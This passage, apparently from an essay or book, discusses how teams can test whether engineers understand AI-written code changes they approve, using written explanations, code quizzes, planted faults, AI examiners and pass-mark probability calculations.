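These students ranked five texts they had just read. The equivalent for an engineer would be to say which of five programs she understands least, and explaining all five would probably help. It might not help her manager rank five engineers, because they may use the same seven-point scale differently. Reflection is much quicker than writing explanations if a team only wants people to be less sure of themselves about complicated systems. But the evidence favours written explanations for finding out which system needs attention first.

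### Two prompts for the same change

Suppose the engineer's team wants to add a question to the approval form for her training program. A weak version would be:

> How well do you understand this change, from 1 to 7? Please say briefly why it should be merged.

She could answer, "6. Training kept running out of memory, the smaller batches fit, and the tests pass." All of this may be true, but she could have written it after reading only the title of the change and the test results.

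A stronger version would be:

> Without looking at the code or asking the agent, describe what the program does from when it reads the first small batch until it is ready to read the fifth. Say how each step leads to the next, and mark any guesses. Then rate from 1 to 7 how well you can explain this mechanism.

She begins confidently by explaining that the program reads a small batch, works out the average error per word and divides it by four. It uses this to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and adds the result to a running total. After the fourth batch, it adjusts the model using the total.

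Then she has to get from there to the fifth batch, and realises she doesn't know what happens to the running total. If the program kept it, the second adjustment would include the first four batches again as well as the next four, and the third would include all twelve. So something has to clear the total, but she can't remember seeing a line that does. She marks the gap, rates herself 4 and goes to look for the line.

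She found the gap because of where her explanation had to end. If the prompt had covered only the steps up to the adjustment, she could have finished without thinking about clearing the total. Whoever writes such a prompt therefore has to know the mechanism fairly well, which makes it more work to write.

She also wrongly claims that dividing by four gives the same result as one large batch, and she doesn't mark this as a guess because she is sure of it. The results match only when the batches are of equal length. Hers vary, so a word in a short batch counts for more than a word in a long one.

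Her rating of 4 reflects the missing step but not her mistake about the division. But she has now written the false claim down, so a colleague who knows that the batches vary in length can correct it.

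## Testing understanding with questions and tasks

A question with a definite answer would have exposed the mistake about batch lengths in the engineer's written explanation. One such question is whether a word in a 100-word batch affects the adjustment more than, less than or as much as a word in a 300-word batch. She would say "as much", but the word in the 100-word batch has three times the effect.

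A set of questions about a piece of code gives an engineer a score to compare with her rating of her own understanding. But people can answer many questions about code correctly without understanding it, so the score is a good measure only if the questions require understanding.

### Questions about people's own programs

Programming teachers have the most experience with this problem, because students often hand in working code that they can't explain. In late 2020, before chatbots could write the code, adults on an online course answered questions about small programs they had just submitted. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) reports that among those whose first program passed its tests, 45 people answered every question acceptably and 27 did not. Nearly everyone could name the two inputs to their function, but a third of the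 class couldn't say where the input values came from when they tested it.

Some wrong answers may only reflect weak English, since many participants were not native speakers. Still, the answers predicted later results. In the next four chapters, people who had answered correctly typically earned 98 per cent of the exercise points, compared with 50 per cent for those who had passed the tests but answered wrongly. A later exercise on loops showed no reliable difference between the two groups. People with more programming experience also answered better, so the questions may partly have measured general skill.

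*Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposes using a computer to generate questions about students' own programs, and distinguishes between knowing a program's text, what it does when it runs, and its purpose. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) asked 291 engineering students two or three simple multiple-choice questions about programs they had written to average rainfall, and 27 per cent got at least one wrong. Students who failed to identify their own variable names did as well on the course as anyone else. Those who misjudged where the program could jump after an error, or what a line was for, did worse, although only ten students got the question about a line's purpose wrong.

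In a pilot by Santos and colleagues, also described by Lehtinen and colleagues, students correctly answered more than 80 per cent of questions about their programs' text but fewer than half of those about what happens when the programs run. Their average confidence was good for both kinds of question. They may have judged their understanding of a program's behaviour by how familiar its text looked, but the averages don't show whether the confident students were the ones who answered incorrectly.

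### What a component is for, and what happens if it changes

Asking what a component is for tests functional understanding. An engineer who answers wrongly can't judge whether the code does its job, because she doesn't know what that job is. A right answer is weaker evidence, because she could have read in the comment above the line, or in the agent's summary, that the division by four keeps the adjustments at their old size.

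Predicting the effect of a change comes closer to testing mechanistic understanding. Qiao and colleagues asked how a web application would behave if somebody removed the code that responds to a particular form. To work this out, a person has to know what else depends on that code. She could still get the answer right for a wrong reason, as Newton did with the dice, by eliminating implausible options, or by knowing how such applications usually work without having read this one.

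One way to check a quiz is to give it to people who haven't read the code. If they score as well as the approver, the quiz isn't measuring what the approver learned from the change. Two students who answered the recognition questions in *(Im)Paired Programming* without reading the code chose correctly 38 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the wording didn't give the answers away.

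### Rebuilding code from an explanation

Written explanations reveal more than multiple-choice answers but take longer to mark. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) proposed giving an explanation of a program to a language model, which writes a new program from the explanation without seeing the original. The explanation passes if the new program gives the correct result on every test case.

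When tested on 6,380 old exam answers, the method agreed moderately with teachers' marks, with a kappa of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were over answers that the teachers had failed and the method passed. For example, one question showed a function that adds up a list and divides by its length. A student who writes exactly that gives the model enough information, but the teachers wanted the student to recognise that the function calculates an average.

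In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny, Prather and colleagues (2024) used the method in a course with about 900 students. Students had up to 20 attempts at each of eight functions, and after every attempt they saw the code rebuilt from their explanation and its test results. At least 96 per cent succeeded on each function, on average within three attempts. Explanations that contained a misconception almost always produced faulty code, but explanations that merely recited the code passed more often than they failed.

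*Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. It uses a model to split each student's explanation into pieces and match them to lines of code. Many pieces suggest that the student went through the code line by line, while a single piece covering the whole function suggests that they saw its purpose. The resulting classifications agreed with human judgements about 81 per cent of the time. An approver, however, should be able to say how the lines work together, which a one-sentence summary of their purpose can leave out as easily as a line-by-line account can.

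Suppose the engineer writes that her program averages the error over all the words in four batches. A model would write code that counts every word equally. A test with batches of different lengths would expose her mistake, but she would pass if all the test batches had the same length. The method would probably also miss the other gap in her explanation, the step that clears the running total, because training programs of this kind normally need that step and a capable model would add it anyway. Better models could therefore cause the method to miss more gaps, by filling in more of what people leave out.

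### Finding faults and extending the system

Planting faults in code avoids the problem of judging explanations, since a reader either marks the faulty line or doesn't. Oertel and colleagues used only faults that let the program compile, so participants couldn't find them just by knowing the language's syntax. They planted four faults in some programs and five in others so that participants couldn't rely on expecting a fixed number.

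An engineer who finds a planted fault may have noticed that a line conflicts with the rest of the program, but she may also just remember what the line looked like, as many participants did, or have an AI find the fault if nobody is watching. The method is poor at revealing what she doesn't know about missing code, such as a step to handle leftover batches when the data run out. It also works badly if the original program is wrong, because an engineer who shares the agent's mistake about batch lengths can find the planted fault and miss the real one.

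Finding a single fault is weak evidence that a person had worked on the code. The success rates in that experiment were 0.80 for AI-chat code and 0.67 for unseen code, so finding one multiplies the odds by only 0.80 / 0.67, or about 1.2, roughly the same as the sign-off in the earlier invented example. A time limit would help, because people were also much slower with unseen code.

*Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) points out that questions about a person's own code usually test comprehension, not the ability to apply it. Asking someone to extend the system without AI tests both. For example, the engineer could be asked to make her program record the average error once per adjustment instead of once per small batch. She would have to find where an adjustment ends, and she would learn whether she can work on the program when the agent is unavailable.

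She could also succeed by copying a nearby pattern, or because the existing code is well organised. Qiao and colleagues found hints that someone can find the right place for a change without understanding its effects. Students whose task results improved more with Copilot tended to improve more at saying where to make a change, but less at explaining the existing code and predicting effects. With 15 students, neither pattern was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Bans on AI are also difficult to enforce, which is one reason *(Im)Paired Programming* gave everyone a limited chatbot for its extension task.

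### An examiner who asks follow-up questions

An examiner can follow a vague answer with a harder or more specific question. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 operating systems students about programs they had submitted, which they were allowed to write with AI. In each 16-minute sitting, the examiner asked three questions about particular lines of code, choosing easier or harder ones depending on the previous answer. Students typed their replies.

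One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-generated, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Another student couldn't explain a command that ends a loop in their own script, claimed the loop kept running, and scored 69. An examination that checked only who had written the code would have missed the first student's understanding.

On the final exercise, examination scores were unrelated to code quality (a correlation of −0.07) but correlated 0.42 with students' grades in the rest of their degree. Grades also reflect general ability and diligence, so their correlation with the scores doesn't show that the examiner measured understanding of the particular program. Students who typed more also scored higher, though this explained only part of the link with grades. No human examined the same students for comparison.

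Students' scores on two different exercises had a correlation of only 0.31. Some of that variation may arise because a student can understand one program better than another, but ranking engineers by a single sitting would be risky.

A fluent student could try to answer with general theory alone, but the marking rules made this harder by reserving top marks for explanations specific to the student's code. To prevent outside help, the university used locked-down computers in a room with cameras, and the instructor checked about five minutes of each hour of recording. An engineer taking the same examination at her own desk could have another AI write her replies.

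### Quizzes before a merge, and who writes the answers

Some tools make developers answer questions before they can merge a change. *PR Quiz* uses AI to write a multiple-choice quiz about a pull request and allows three attempts by default. Its launch post, *Show HN* (2025), says it blocks the merge until the developer passes. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool, Commit Comprehension Gate, in which Claude writes questions about the changed lines.

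Published trials of either tool are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the quizzes improve understanding or mainly delay merges. Developers can paste the questions into a chatbot instead of working out the answers. According to a summary of the Commit Comprehension Gate post, that tool keeps its answer key in a hidden comment, in an encoding anyone can reverse. Questions about only the changed lines may also miss what the change depends on elsewhere.

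The answer key may be wrong. If an agent built most of a system, perhaps no human knows the right answers. If the same model writes the code, the questions and the key, one error can appear in all three. Suppose that, according to the key, the four small batches always give the same result as one large batch. The engineer would get a point for her mistake, and a colleague who answered correctly would lose one.

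Repeating the marking doesn't necessarily expose errors, because a marker can make the same mistake each time. In the operating systems course, a separate AI reviewer wrongly deducted points in 148 of 216 code reviews because of a fault in a file that the staff had supplied. When Sarne and colleagues later had the reviewer mark a sample of submissions five more times, its scores barely changed.

A team can answer questions about the effect of a change by making the change in a copy of the program and running it. Suppose somebody deletes the division by four. The engineer's program uses the simplest rule for adjusting a model, so each adjustment becomes four times as large. The adjustments would hardly change under Adam, a common rule that rescales them automatically, so someone who wrote the answer key from general knowledge could easily choose the wrong answer.

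Running the program doesn't show why it behaves as it does or whether anyone wanted that behaviour. The correct answer to a question about purpose has to come from someone who knows what the system is for, but that person doesn't need to have read the code.

### A test for one AI-written change

A team could test the engineer's understanding of the change to her training program in under an hour. A colleague drafts twelve questions about the effects of possible changes, with AI help if necessary, and checks each answer by running an altered copy. Four of the questions might be:

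| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a word in a 100-word batch count for more than a word in a 300-word batch? | Yes, three times as much |
| If the program never cleared its running total, what would the second adjustment include? | The first four batches again, as well as the next four |
| If each adjustment used eight batches instead of four, and nobody changed the schedule, where would the learning rate finish? | Halfway through its schedule |
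| If somebody deleted the division by four, how would the adjustments change? | They would be four times as large |

The test then has four steps:

1. Before seeing the questions, the engineer privately writes down how many of the twelve she expects to get right. Nobody uses this number to judge her, so she has no reason to inflate it.
2. She answers the questions with the code open, but without AI and without running the program.
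3. She looks for one planted fault in a throwaway copy, with a five-minute limit. In this copy, the learning-rate schedule advances after every small batch instead of after every adjustment. She has to mark the line and say what would go wrong, because remembering the original line shouldn't be enough.
4. She compares her prediction with her score on the questions. She records the fault separately, since a single success or failure would add little to the score.

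Suppose an engineer predicted she would answer 10 of 12 questions correctly and scored 7. If her chance on each question had been 10 in 12, she would have scored 7 or lower only about 4 per cent of the time, so she probably overrated herself. A score of 8 would be weaker evidence of this, because she would score 8 or lower about one time in eight. Either way, she can use the questions she missed to decide what to look up. The team could estimate bias and ranking accuracy only after repeating the test with other people or systems, because both measures require many ratings and scores.

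### What a pass shows

A team might prefer a pass mark, such as 9 out of 12. If the questions are independent and someone has the same chance *p* of answering each correctly, the probability of exactly *k* correct answers is

C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from twelve. Adding the probabilities for 9, 10, 11 and 12 gives the chance of passing.

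| Correct answers | 60% chance on each question | 90% chance on each question |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 23.0% |
| 11 | 1.7% | 37.7% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Pass | 22.5% | 97.4% |

Nearly a quarter of people with the weaker grasp would pass by luck. A pass is still much better evidence than a signature, because it multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the stronger group by about 4.3 (97.4 / 22.5), compared with 1.19 for the invented sign-off.

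Retakes weaken that evidence. With three attempts, each with new questions, 54 per cent of the weaker group and practically all of the stronger group would eventually pass, so the ratio would fall to about 1.9. If the questions stayed the same, people could also learn from their earlier mistakes.

Overlapping questions cause a similar problem. If the twelve questions test only four facts, with three questions on each, someone who knows a fact gets all three right and someone who doesn't gets all three wrong. The weaker group would then pass 48 per cent of the time on a single attempt. Writing more questions about the same lines would not help much.

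Engineers will also prepare for a test once their merges depend on it. This is useful if they have to study the change to do well, as Sarne and colleagues intended when they had the examiner write its questions during the exam. It is less useful if engineers learn the usual questions and memorise an agent's answers. Students who retook an exam in the operating systems course gained a median of 11 points. Some may have understood more by then, but many had asked for a retake because their first score was low, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the gain. Private predictions would also become unreliable if managers rewarded accuracy, because an engineer could predict 6 and deliberately score 6.

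AI has made questioning cheap, but testing understanding still takes people's time. Sarne and colleagues paid an average of at most $1.37 per sitting for the models, and estimate that human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the questioning alone. Building their system took about 80 hours, and running it took another 40. The London startup whose approvals Bashi examined merged 263 changes in two weeks. Testing understanding of each change for half an hour would have taken about 130 hours, more than half of its three engineers' normal working hours for that period.

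Each month, a team could choose a few changes at random and test the engineers who approved them, soon after they sign off. Engineers wouldn't know in advance which approvals would lead to a test, and the team could estimate how often approvers understand the changes they approve.
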